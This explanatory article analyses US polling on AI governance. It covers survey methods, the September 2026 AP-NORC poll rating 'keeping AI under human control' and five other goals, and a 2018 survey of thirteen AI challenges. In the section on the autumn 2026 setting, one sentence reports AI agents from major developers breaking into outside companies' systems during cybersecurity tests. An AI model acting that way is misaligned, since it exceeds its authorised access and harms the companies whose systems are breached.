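# Public demand for keeping AI under human control: what surveys show about priorities for government action

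## How polls find out what people want government to do about AI

Pollsters usually measure what people want their government to do about artificial intelligence (AI) by offering a list of goals, such as keeping AI under human control, protecting workers, limiting environmental harm, growing the economy, promoting innovation or competing with China. "Human control" here means that people can still direct, correct and stop AI systems, though pollsters seldom define it further for respondents. Other questions cover safety measures, which are rules or actions meant to prevent serious harm from AI, such as required testing, independent standards and slower development.

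In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe a Purdue University database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. They complain that researchers word their questions inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare. They also say that even a simple switch in terminology can change the answers a lot. Two polls that seem to contradict each other may only have asked different things.

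### Kinds of question

In an importance rating, people score each goal separately, for example from "extremely important" down to "not at all important". They don't have to choose between goals, so they can call every one very important. Ratings are good at identifying which goals people widely approve of and which they care little about, but they give no direct evidence of what anyone would sacrifice. The Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC), run by a news agency and a research institute at the University of Chicago, used ratings for the six goals in its September 2026 poll.

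A forced-choice question makes people pick one of two or more goals or statements. Suppose 80 out of 100 people rate goals A and B both very important, and the other 20 rate neither that highly. A pollster who collects ratings will report a tie at 80%. A second pollster makes the same people choose. Of the 80 who wanted both, 60 pick B and 20 pick A. If the remaining 20 split evenly, B wins by 70 to 30. It is then true both that 80% call A very important and that most people put B ahead of A, so a campaigner can quote whichever result suits them. A reader who sees only A's 30% in the forced choice can't tell that 80% of people think A is very important.

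The result of a forced choice also depends on the alternative offered. *Views of AI and data centers*, from the progressive American polling project Navigator Research, tested one argument for building more data centers, which was about jobs, growth and keeping up with China, against two rebuttals. The milder rebuttal accepted the building but called for protecting consumers and the environment and making tech companies pay their fair share. It beat the argument for building by 44 points. The harsher rebuttal, which called for slowing or stopping construction, won by 4.

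Trade-off questions name a drawback of a policy and ask whether people still support it. A hypothetical example is "Would you support required safety testing if it delayed new AI products by a year?" If support drops from 80% to 60% when the drawback is mentioned, the pollster learns something about how firm that support was. But respondents may not believe the drawback or care about it, and a pollster can make it sound trivial or ruinous with a few words. Respondents also give up nothing when they accept a drawback in a survey.

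In a conjoint experiment, people compare two policy packages side by side and pick the better one, usually several times with new packages. Each package has an entry for features such as testing, who sets the standards, and the cost to consumers, and these entries vary at random. This lets researchers compare all the packages that require testing with all those that don't. If people choose packages with required testing 58% of the time and packages without it 42% of the time, testing adds 16 points to a package's appeal, averaged over the other features. The method is hard for respondents to game, and it isolates the effect of each feature, as researchers have done for safety and innovation in seven countries. The 16-point effect is not the share of people who want testing, and it would change if the packages had included different features.

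Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Pollsters usually measure it by asking what the country's most important problem is, a question listed in a late September poll of 1,429 registered voters by The Economist/YouGov (2026). Answers can show how AI ranks against prices, health care or immigration, but not what voters want done about AI. A person may favor strict rules on AI and still vote based on the cost of groceries, so a policy can have near-universal support even when the issue's salience score is close to zero.

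Smaller design choices also matter within each of these formats. Pollsters often reverse the order of the answers for half the sample, because the order can affect what people pick. They must also decide whether to let people say they have no view. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, told 80,000 Hours that on some AI questions up to about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" when Pew offers it. The share can be higher on technical matters. In an early 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, a third of adults gave no preference when asked whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI.

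### Rating against ranking

Survey researchers were debating ratings long before anyone polled on AI. Their classic experiment was part of the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey that NORC runs. Interviewers asked about 13 qualities a child might have, including honesty, good manners, obedience and curiosity. Each respondent got a randomly chosen version of the question. In the ranking versions, people chose the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. In the rating version, they scored each quality separately on a five-point scale.

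Alwin and Krosnick analyzed the results in *The measurement of values in surveys*. A working version of the study, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives the figures for parents, 655 of whom ranked the qualities and 318 of whom rated them. The two methods put the qualities in almost the same overall order, with a correlation of 0.966, where 1 would mean identical orders. Honesty came first in both. Of the parents who ranked, 66% put it in their top three, and of those who rated, 66% called it extremely important. The methods differed more on qualities further down the list. Only 6% of those who ranked put being neat and clean in their top three, but 25% of those who rated called it extremely important. On average, parents who rated the qualities called between four and five of them extremely important.

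At the level of individual parents, the two methods gave different results. Parents who ranked self-direction highly (good judgment, curiosity) tended to rank conformity low (obedience, neatness), as one would expect of opposed values. But parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too (a correlation of 0.68). The researchers suspected that some people give higher ratings than others, whatever the item. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion also accounted for 44% of the variation in the ranked values, compared with 27% in the rated ones.

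Krosnick and Alwin (1988) took up that suspicion in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, proposing that some respondents avoid a hard choice by rating everything as highly and equally desirable. When they removed those respondents from the data, the ratings gave much the same results as rankings usually do, and they concluded that ranking may be the better method. But Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, reported evidence that ratings are the more valid measure. Ranking also takes three times as long as rating, according to one 1979 estimate, and this is much of the reason pollsters with long questionnaires prefer ratings.

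When a poll asks people to rate several goals for AI, the resulting ranking is fairly trustworthy, at least where the gaps are wide, but the percentages themselves are less so. Comparisons between political parties also need care, since one party's supporters may simply rate everything higher. Pollsters do catch the most careless respondents. AP-NORC removed 83 interviews from a July 2026 poll because people had skipped at least half the questions, rushed through, or given identical answers in every grid. These checks don't remove someone who gives six AI goals the same top rating but varies their answers elsewhere, and that person may be sincere.

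### Samples, weights and margins of error

The best polls use a probability panel, a group of people the pollster recruits at random from the whole population to take surveys. NORC draws U.S. households at random from a list that covers about 97% of them, and contacts them by mail, email, telephone and in person. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that, for the same July poll, 24.9% of the sampled households joined the panel and 29.7% of the members invited to the survey completed it. Multiplying these rates gives a response rate of 7.4%.

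An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and the pollster weights their answers to make the sample resemble the population. It is much cheaper, and many polls about AI rely on one, but its results can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the research website Our World in Data, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its probability panel and found 3%.

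Weighting means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If young men make up 15% of adults but only 10% of a sample, each young man counts as one and a half people. Both kinds of pollster do this, using similar traits. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 vote. *AI Toplines* (2026), from AIPI, a think tank that advocates AI regulation, describes a sample of 1,007 likely voters from web panels, weighted by nearly the same traits and by whether they passed attention checks. (A topline is a pollster's document that gives each question's exact wording and overall percentages.) Weights can correct only for the traits used, so if people who sign up for online surveys are also unusually fond of technology or unusually willing to click "agree", adjusting for age or education will not reliably remove that bias.

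The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone would usually move a result, stated at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or about 0.98 / √*n*.

The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 had 2,140 respondents, for which this formula gives a margin of error of about 2.1 points. AP-NORC's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), gives 2.9. The difference comes from the design effect, the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance (the square of the statistical error). Squaring the ratio of 2.9 to 2.1 gives a design effect of about 1.9, which means the 2,140 interviews carry about as much information as 1,140 from a perfect random sample. Few pollsters publish this factor, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)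 does, reporting 1,320 adults, a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points. Multiplying the formula's result by the square root of 1.67 gives 3.49.

Margins of error grow quickly for subgroups of a sample. The AP-NORC (2026) topline for the September poll lists margins of 4.3 points for Democrats, 4.7 for Republicans and 6.6 for independents. The margin on the difference between Democrats and Republicans is roughly 6.4 points, larger than either party's own, so a gap of four or five points between them may be due to chance alone.

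A small margin of error also doesn't show that a poll is accurate. CBS News (2026) reported a margin of 2.7 points for a May poll of 2,064 adults, conducted with YouGov, which mainly uses an opt-in panel. That margin is smaller than AP-NORC's, even though AP-NORC polled slightly more people. But the calculation for an opt-in sample assumes that weighting has made the volunteers equivalent to a random sample, which is uncertain. For either kind of panel, the margin doesn't account for errors caused by badly worded questions.

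### The setting in autumn 2026

Much of the recent polling took place during an unusually public argument about control of AI. News emerged between July and September 2026 that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Donald Trump objected that China would gain an advantage. Data centers had also become a prominent issue in major midterm races. People asked about "human control" or "competing with China" that September may well have had these events in mind, and the same words could have meant something vaguer to them a year earlier.

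### Five surveys with different wordings

Comparing polls that asked about the same thing in different words is one way to find out how much a result depends on the question. Roser did this in November 2026 for Americans' general view of AI. He included only surveys with probability samples and published wordings, and found five. The table adds some figures from the Annenberg topline and from coverage of the Gallup and Ipsos surveys in Semafor and in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

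| Pollster and partners | US adults and dates in 2026 | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 3,488, June 22–28 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup, Bentley University | 3,270, May 4–11 | Nearly 40%: more harm than good | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397, March 19–23 | 55% expect more harm | 34% expect more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320, June 16–July 19 | 39% expect a negative impact on the US over ten years | 18% expect a positive one |
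| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 2,545, October 9–13 | Most say bad for society; 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

In all five polls, more people are negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap varies with the wording. Negative answers outnumber positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's poll and by about eight to five in Quinnipiac's. Much of this difference comes from the middle answer. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Annenberg also has a middle answer, which 35% chose. At Quinnipiac, 89% chose either "more good" or "more harm", leaving only 11% for anything else, and the positive share is almost four times Pew's. Many people in Pew's middle group would presumably lean one way or the other if pressed, quite a few of them toward AI.

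The other remedy is to repeat the same question without changing its wording. In a topline from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% by August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three surveys since then.

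## The AP-NORC poll of September 2026: six goals rated by importance

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. The Associated Press and NORC paid for the poll, according to the AP-NORC topline. Respondents came from AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability panel, and answered online, by landline or by cell phone. The phone interviews matter because an online-only poll about technology would miss many of the people who use it least.

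AP-NORC asked people how important each of six goals should be in the U.S. government's approach to AI. The table shows the share who called each goal "extremely" or "very" important, using rounded figures from Ortutay and Sanders, such as "about 8 in 10". The party comparisons come from Ortutay and Sanders and from Labow, who wrote AP-NORC's own summary.

| Goal | Extremely or very important | Party difference |
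|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar in both parties |
| Protecting U.S. workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar in both parties |
| Minimizing environmental harm | Most | Democrats higher |
| Growing the U.S. economy | Most | Republicans higher |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half | Similar in both parties |
| Competing with other countries like China | Slightly fewer than for innovation | Republicans higher |

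"Most" is the least precise of these descriptions. It implies that the shares for the environment and economic growth were above half and presumably below 8 in 10, but not which goal came third. Combining "extremely" and "very" important also hides how strongly people feel. For example, if 60% of adults had called human control extremely important and 20% very important, while the figures for protecting workers were 40% and 40%, the two goals would still appear tied at 80%.

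The order of the goals probably had little effect on their ratings. For another list in the same poll, about President Trump's handling of various issues, AP-NORC put the items in random order and reversed the answer options for half the sample. It likely did the same for the goals.

The wording of the goals may have mattered more, and may explain some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. It is hard to object to "keeping AI under human control" because the phrase doesn't mention any rules, drawbacks or people who would lose out. Competing with other countries is easier to dislike because some people reject the rivalry itself. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that she couldn't accept the argument that Americans have to do something because China is doing it.

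### Where Democrats and Republicans agree

Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high ratings to human control, innovation and protecting workers. Sampling error could hide a real difference of five or six points, but a gap as wide as the 22 points separating them on the pace of AI development would have been obvious.

This agreement probably doesn't come from one party's supporters rating everything higher. Republicans rated economic growth and competition higher than Democrats did, and Democrats rated limiting environmental harm higher. If either party's supporters were much more generous raters overall, they would probably have rated most of the goals higher.

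A large majority of each party gives the same answer on human control and workers. The parties also resemble each other on innovation, but because both are divided, with about half of each rating it highly.

A poll with a different format had a similar result on control. In June 2026 the communications firm Narrative Strategies showed 1,033 registered voters a list of concerns about AI and let them pick more than one. "Humans losing control of powerful AI systems" was a concern for 50% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats. With about 460 people in each party, the margin of error on that difference is at least 6.5 points, so the Republicans' lead may be due to chance. Job losses were a concern for 47% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats.

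The disagreements follow familiar party lines. Eight days before the interviews began, Labow (2026) reported in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* that people were already worried about how data centers affect electricity prices, power supplies and water.

The parties differ on competition with China, so the overall figure at the bottom of the table represents neither of them well. If they were 20 points apart, for example, an overall figure a little under half would mean about 58% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats. Human control would still rank above competition in both parties, but by about 20 points among Republicans and 40 among Democrats.

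### The pace of development

AP-NORC also found that 64% of adults say AI in the United States is developing too fast, 27% say the pace is about right and 8% say it is too slow.

Among Democrats 76% chose "too fast", against 54% of Republicans, with people who lean toward a party counted as its supporters. That is a gap of 22 points. Since the two groups don't overlap, the margin on the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared margins (4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans):

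√(4.3² + 4.7²) = √40.58 ≈ 6.4

The gap is therefore 22 points, plus or minus about 6.4, or roughly 16 to 28. Dividing 6.4 by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 3.3 points. The gap is nearly seven times that, so chance can't plausibly explain it. This calculation slightly overstates the margin, because results further from 50% have smaller margins. At 76%, the Democrats' margin is about 3.7 points rather than 4.3, which reduces the margin on the gap to about 6.0.

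The poll gives stronger evidence of a party gap than of a Republican majority. The Republican result of 54% has a margin of error of 4.7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 59%, and Ortutay and Sanders sensibly write that "about half" of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. A poll taken a week earlier for The Economist found a similar party gap on a different question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

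AP-NORC interviewed far more Democrats (1,066) than Republicans (669) and relies on weighting to correct for this. An error in the weighted party balance would change the result little. Shifting ten percentage points of the weighted sample from Democrats to Republicans would lower the overall 64% by only 2.2 points, a tenth of the gap between the parties.

The overall figure is also close to the 63% that Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported in February 2026. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while the three answers about pace account for 99% of AP-NORC's sample. AP-NORC's "too fast" share is only one point higher than Pew's, but its other two answers total 35%, compared with 21% in Pew's poll. People who think AI is moving too fast seem to say so in either format, while those who are unsure may mostly choose "about right" when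 a poll doesn't record "not sure". Opinion may also have moved in the seven months between the surveys.

People under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people aged 60 or older, according to Ortutay and Sanders, who give no figures for the two groups. Young adults led in adopting AI in earlier AP-NORC research, so using it more doesn't seem to have made them comfortable with the pace. Party may explain some of the age gap, since younger Americans are more likely to be Democrats.

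Some adults want AI kept under human control but don't think it is developing too fast. If 80% of adults rate control highly and 64% think AI is developing too fast, at least 16% must hold the first view without the second. Among Republicans the minimum is about 26%, assuming that roughly 80% of them rate control highly. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that she has "all the normal concerns" about AI but that its speed "doesn't really bother" her. People like her could support rules on AI and oppose a slowdown, and they help explain how the parties can agree on control while disagreeing so much about pace.

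### Trust in Trump and the parties

Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 67% disapproved. His AI rating looks less harsh when compared with his other ratings in the same poll.

| Trump's handling of | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| His job as president | 31% | 69% |
| AI | 31% | 67% |
| The economy | 26% | 73% |
| Immigration | 39% | 60% |

Trump's rating on AI matches his overall rating, which was the lowest in a series AP-NORC has kept since March 2017. Many respondents probably had no opinion of his AI policy separate from their opinion of him. Some did, such as Stewart, who complained that Trump opposes regulation and lets companies do whatever they want. But the question doesn't separate people who want more regulation from people who dislike the president for other reasons, so advocates of AI safety measures can't count the 67% as supporters.

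When AP-NORC asked which party people trust to do a better job on AI, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error. Another 39% trusted neither, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Even among each party's own supporters, only about half thought their party would handle AI better, and roughly 3 in 10 trusted neither. The answer options make a large difference. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so almost everyone chose a party.

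AP-NORC's remaining AI questions were about the election. Twenty-one percent of adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote (12%) or register (10%), or to decide whom to vote for (10%).

### How much the order of the goals proves

Ortutay and Sanders open their story by reporting that the vast majority of Americans want the government to "prioritize" human control and protecting workers. Fortune reprinted the story as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), with a headline that 8 in 10 want AI "kept under human control". Both are reasonable summaries of a long question, but "prioritize" usually means putting one thing ahead of another, and AP-NORC didn't ask respondents to rank the goals.

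If 80% of adults rate human control highly and 80% rate protecting workers highly, then at least 60% rate both highly, because only 20% are missing from each group. The published shares don't show which goal this majority would give up if they had to choose. Some evidence suggests they would keep the economic one. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, a pollster writes that voters lean toward economic disruption when asked to choose whether it or AI falling out of human control worries them more. That question was about worries, and a person can worry more about losing a job while thinking that loss of control is the government's business. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the tie between the top two goals as proof that the public would put control first.

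Some respondents may not have seen protecting jobs and keeping AI under human control as separate goals. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines turn on people, and said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going. Keeping a human at the wheel would address both of his concerns. For an AI safety researcher, however, human control could still be missing even if truck drivers kept their jobs, because nobody might be able to shut down the most capable systems.

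The phrase could also mean human oversight of everyday decisions. When Narrative Strategies asked about AI making decisions about people "without enough human judgment or a clear way to challenge mistakes", 80% of voters were very or somewhat concerned, split evenly between the two answers. The same share rated human control highly in AP-NORC's poll, but the Narrative Strategies question is more about things like loan applications and medical claims than runaway machines. The similar figures don't prove that people had the same thing in mind, but they show that an 8-in-10 result could arise without widespread fear of losing control of advanced AI.

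The question about goals also didn't mention any particular policy. Both a senator who wants a federal license for every advanced model and one who would leave control to the companies' own safety teams could cite the 8 in 10 figure. Even the question about pace didn't ask what the government should do. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a legal limit on training new models, or only want Congress to pass laws more quickly.

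Human control's first place also depends on which six goals AP-NORC included, and it might have ranked third or fourth on a longer list. In the Narrative Strategies poll, job losses (48%) and losing control (46%) again came close together, but misinformation and scams (59%) and privacy (50%) ranked above both, and unsafe use by children and teenagers tied with losing control. AP-NORC's list had no separate goal for misinformation and scams, privacy, or unsafe use by children and teenagers. Stewart, for one, said the country needed to protect children, teenagers and privacy.

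Even so, there is a strong case that the gap between the top and bottom of the table is real. People who rate everything highly raise every goal equally, so the gap must come from people who rated the goals differently. In the poll, 80% of adults rated human control highly and about 50% rated competition with China highly. At least 30% must therefore have rated control highly but not competition. At most 20% can have done the opposite, because only 20% did not rate control highly, and in that case the group favoring control would be 50%. So among people who rated only one of the two goals highly, those who favored control outnumbered the others by at least five to two. This is close to what a forced-choice question is meant to measure.

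The same arithmetic shows no net preference between the control and worker goals. Both were at 80%, so the group that favored one was the same size as the group that favored the other, whether each was 20% of adults or nearly zero.

Chance can't account for the distance either. When the same people rate two goals, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*),

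where *b* is the share who rated only the first goal highly, *c* is the share who rated only the second highly, and *n* is the effective sample size, about 1,140 here. For control against competition, the least favorable case is *b* = 50% and *c* = 20%, which gives a margin of about 4.5 points on a gap of 30. For control against workers, the margin could be as large as 3.7 points. One of them may therefore be slightly ahead of the other in the population, and a poll of this size might not detect it.

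Making people choose between the goals might not change the order much either. It barely did in the 1980 experiment on children's qualities, and innovation seems to stay low when people have to choose. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that when a Fox News poll made registered voters choose, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. "The public interest" is a much broader aim than human control and even harder to vote against, so the result is better evidence that voters give innovation little weight than that they give control a lot.

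## An earlier list: thirteen AI problems rated by Americans in 2018

In June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, Americans rated a longer list of AI problems that included privacy and misinformation, both of which AP-NORC left off its list of goals. Zhang and Dafoe ran this survey from the University of Oxford and described it in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for it. YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online panel between June 6 and 14, then narrowed them to a sample of 2,000 that resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education.

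Each respondent was shown five of the thirteen "AI governance challenges", chosen at random and presented one at a time with a short explanation. This produced between 738 and 807 ratings per challenge without making the questionnaire exhausting. Because the selection was random, one challenge could get a more worried group of raters than another only by chance.

Respondents answered three questions about each challenge. Two were about how likely it was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, one for the United States and one for the whole world. The third was about how important it was "for tech companies and governments to carefully manage" the challenge. For this question, people could answer "very important" (scored as 3), "somewhat important" (2), "not too important" (1), "not at all important" (0) or "I don't know".

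### The order of the thirteen

The table ranks the challenges by mean importance. The means and likelihoods come from *Appendix C* of the survey's first report, and the percentages from its topline, *Appendix B*.

| Challenge | Mean importance (0 to 3) | "Very important" | Mean likelihood in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 2.62 | 64% | 67% |
| Cyber attacks | 2.59 | 62% | 66% |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.58 | 58% | 55% |
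| Surveillance | 2.56 | 59% | 69% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2.56 | 59% | 62% |
| Value alignment | 2.55 | 56% | 60% |
| Hiring bias | 2.54 | 57% | 60% |
| Digital manipulation | 2.53 | 58% | 69% |
| Criminal justice bias | 2.53 | 56% | 56% |
| Disease diagnosis | 2.52 | 56% | 60% |
| U.S.-China arms race | 2.52 | 56% | 60% |
| Technological unemployment | 2.50 | 54% | 62% |
| Critical AI systems failure | 2.47 | 53% | 55% |

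Every mean lies between "somewhat" and "very" important, and only 0.15 points separate the top from the bottom. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) gives standard errors of about 0.03 for most of the means, so the margin of error on the difference between two of them is about 0.08. Data privacy is clearly ahead of critical AI systems failure, but most adjacent challenges in the table are too close to rank reliably. Value alignment, in sixth place, is within 0.08 of every other challenge, so its exact rank is very uncertain.

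The survey's first report, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), named surveillance, digital manipulation, cyber attacks and data privacy as the top four. The selection reflects likelihood as well as importance, so it includes digital manipulation despite its middling importance score. When the researchers multiplied importance by likelihood in the United States, these four scored between 1.71 and 1.77, and autonomous vehicles came next at 1.58. Likelihood largely determines the combined order because the highest likelihood is 26% above the lowest, compared with only 6% for importance.

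All four were also in the news. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018 about the leak of Facebook users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which announced its closure five weeks before the survey began. A poll taken in a different month might have had a different top four.

Ratings varied more by respondent than by challenge. About 85% of Americans aged 73 and over called each challenge very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees gave lower ratings across the list. Older people may have been more worried about everything from hiring software to autonomous weapons, or they may have been more inclined to choose the top rating.

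### Where human control stood

None of the thirteen challenges used the phrase "human control". The closest were value alignment and critical AI systems failure, and their descriptions were very different.

The goal of value alignment was to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Respondents read that AI would increasingly make decisions without human input and could unintentionally go against its users' values, "such as physically harming people". For critical AI systems failure, they read that accidents in military systems or infrastructure could cause "10 percent or more of all humans to die".

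Preventing the deaths of more than 700 million people came last, below preventing bias in hiring, which is strange if the scores are taken literally. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that respondents must have taken probability into account and gave a lower score to a disaster they thought unlikely. They recommend reading all the importance scores this way.

The data only partly support them. Critical AI systems failure did have one of the two lowest likelihood ratings, and importance and likelihood are modestly correlated across the thirteen challenges, at about 0.4. But people ranked autonomous weapons third for importance, even though they thought them just as unlikely to affect large numbers of Americans.

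The likelihoods are also hard to believe. On average, respondents gave critical AI systems failures a 58% chance of affecting large numbers of people around the world within ten years. In another part of the survey, people rated five of fifteen global risks. One of the fifteen was "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence", a far broader category, yet its average was only 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. It makes little sense for AI to be more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to cause widespread harm. Many respondents were probably thinking of ordinary failures, such as a blackout at a hospital, and paid little attention to the death toll. If so, their importance ratings aren't about human extinction or anything near it.

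Other descriptions also mentioned control. Respondents read that autonomous weapons can attack "without control by humans", and the paragraph on the U.S.-China arms race warned of military systems that neither country could fully understand or control. Human control ranked third, sixth, joint tenth or last, depending on which challenge is taken to represent it. The choice matters less than these ranks suggest, because the scores were close. More than half of Americans called each of these challenges very important, and few called any of them unimportant.

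### The same list put to AI researchers

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate a similar list. They emailed 3,030 people who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in the field, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Funding came from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a U.S. Defense Department program. Each researcher rated five of thirteen issues on a slider from 0 to 3 that allowed decimals.

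Data privacy, surveillance and autonomous vehicles were in the top five for both the public and the researchers. Researchers were less concerned than the public about hiring bias (2.18 against 2.54) and about supporting people who lose their jobs to automation (2.27 against 2.50). But the researchers saw only a one-line version of each issue, without the explanatory paragraph, and some of these lines differed from the public's in important ways.

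| Issue | What the public read | What researchers read | Public mean | Researchers' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical AI systems failure | Accidents that could kill at least 10% of humans | "a multi-day regional power outage or a trillion dollar market crash" | 2.47 | 2.57 |
| Value alignment | "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", with an example of physical harm | The same phrase, without the example | 2.55 | 2.35 |
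| Autonomous weapons | Ban their use | Develop treaties to prevent their misuse | 2.58 | 2.47 |
| U.S.-China rivalry | "Prevent escalation of a U.S.-China AI arms race" | "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" | 2.52 | 1.77 |

Critical AI systems failure came third among researchers and last among the public, but the two groups were rating different events. Researchers rated a long power cut or a market crash, which is far easier to imagine happening within ten years than the death of a tenth of humanity, the event the public rated. The gap in rankings therefore doesn't show that experts took dangerous failures more seriously than the public did.

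Value alignment is a fairer comparison, because the main phrase was the same for both groups. Researchers rated it 0.20 points lower than the public did, and it came tenth on their list. But 68% of researchers in the same survey said AI safety research should have a higher priority than it did. The survey described this research as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions.

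The widest gap by far was over China. The public's mean rating was 2.52 and the researchers' was 1.77, the only mean in either group below "somewhat important". The difference of 0.75 is about ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues suspect their phrasing may be responsible. Researchers may have believed that the risks of competition were real but doubted that the "tech companies and governments" doing the competing could reduce them by managing them carefully. Where researchers had gone to university didn't explain much. Those who took their first degrees in Europe averaged 1.59, those in the United States 1.90 and those in China 2.26, but only 17 people with Chinese degrees rated the issue, and the difference between the American and Chinese groups was not statistically significant.

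The public had also read a frightening paragraph about an arms race that could escalate rapidly and involve nuclear weapons, while researchers read a single dry phrase. An experiment elsewhere in the 2018 survey gives some idea of how much such a paragraph affects answers. All participants in the experiment read that an AI arms race was beginning. One randomly chosen group then read almost the same warning about escalation, followed by a quote from Elon Musk about World War Three, while a control group read nothing more.

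The warning had little effect on opinions about policy. In *Appendix B*, 49% of the control group agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and 14% disagreed. Among those who read the warning, 46% agreed and 20% disagreed. About half of each group supported working hard to cooperate with China. Importance ratings may be easier to change than opinions about policy, but these small differences suggest that the warning doesn't explain the whole gap between the public and researchers.

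### What can be compared with 2026

In 2018, 77% of Americans called value alignment very or somewhat important. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 8 in 10 wanted government to keep AI under human control. The similar percentages don't show that opinion stayed the same, because the 2026 figure counts only "extremely" and "very" important, while the 2018 figure includes "somewhat important," the second-highest answer in that survey. Counting only "very important" brings the 2018 figure down to 56%, or 66% if people who answered "I don't know" are left out. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 2026 result either, because people may use "very important" differently when there is a stronger answer above it.

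The 2018 question also covered companies and governments together, while AP-NORC asked specifically about the U.S. government's approach. Someone answering the 2018 question could call a challenge very important and want companies to deal with it without any new laws. Many Americans might have preferred that at the time, since about 4 in 10 had at least a fair amount of confidence in tech companies to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with about a quarter for the federal government.

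Goals with similar names can also be very different. A challenge about workers came twelfth in 2018, while protecting workers tied for first in 2026, but the 2018 goal was to guarantee a good standard of living to people who had already lost their jobs to automation. A voter who dislikes welfare programs might reject that and still want the government to protect jobs. The goals on China are almost opposites, because the 2018 goal of preventing an arms race is a reason to restrain competition, while AP-NORC asked about competing.

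The spread of the ratings can't be compared either. "Very important" answers varied by only 11 points across the 2018 list, while more than 30 points separated the top and bottom of AP-NORC's. The difference doesn't show that Americans became more selective, because all thirteen challenges in 2018 were problems to prevent or manage, with no equivalent of economic growth or technological innovation. For the same reason, the 2018 list can't show whether people already put safety ahead of innovation.

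Age differences in opinion may have shifted since 2018. Younger adults gave the lowest importance ratings that year and were more supportive of developing AI. In AP-NORC's poll, however, people under 30 were more concerned about AI's pace than those aged 60 or older. This is only weak evidence of a shift, because importance and pace are different questions.

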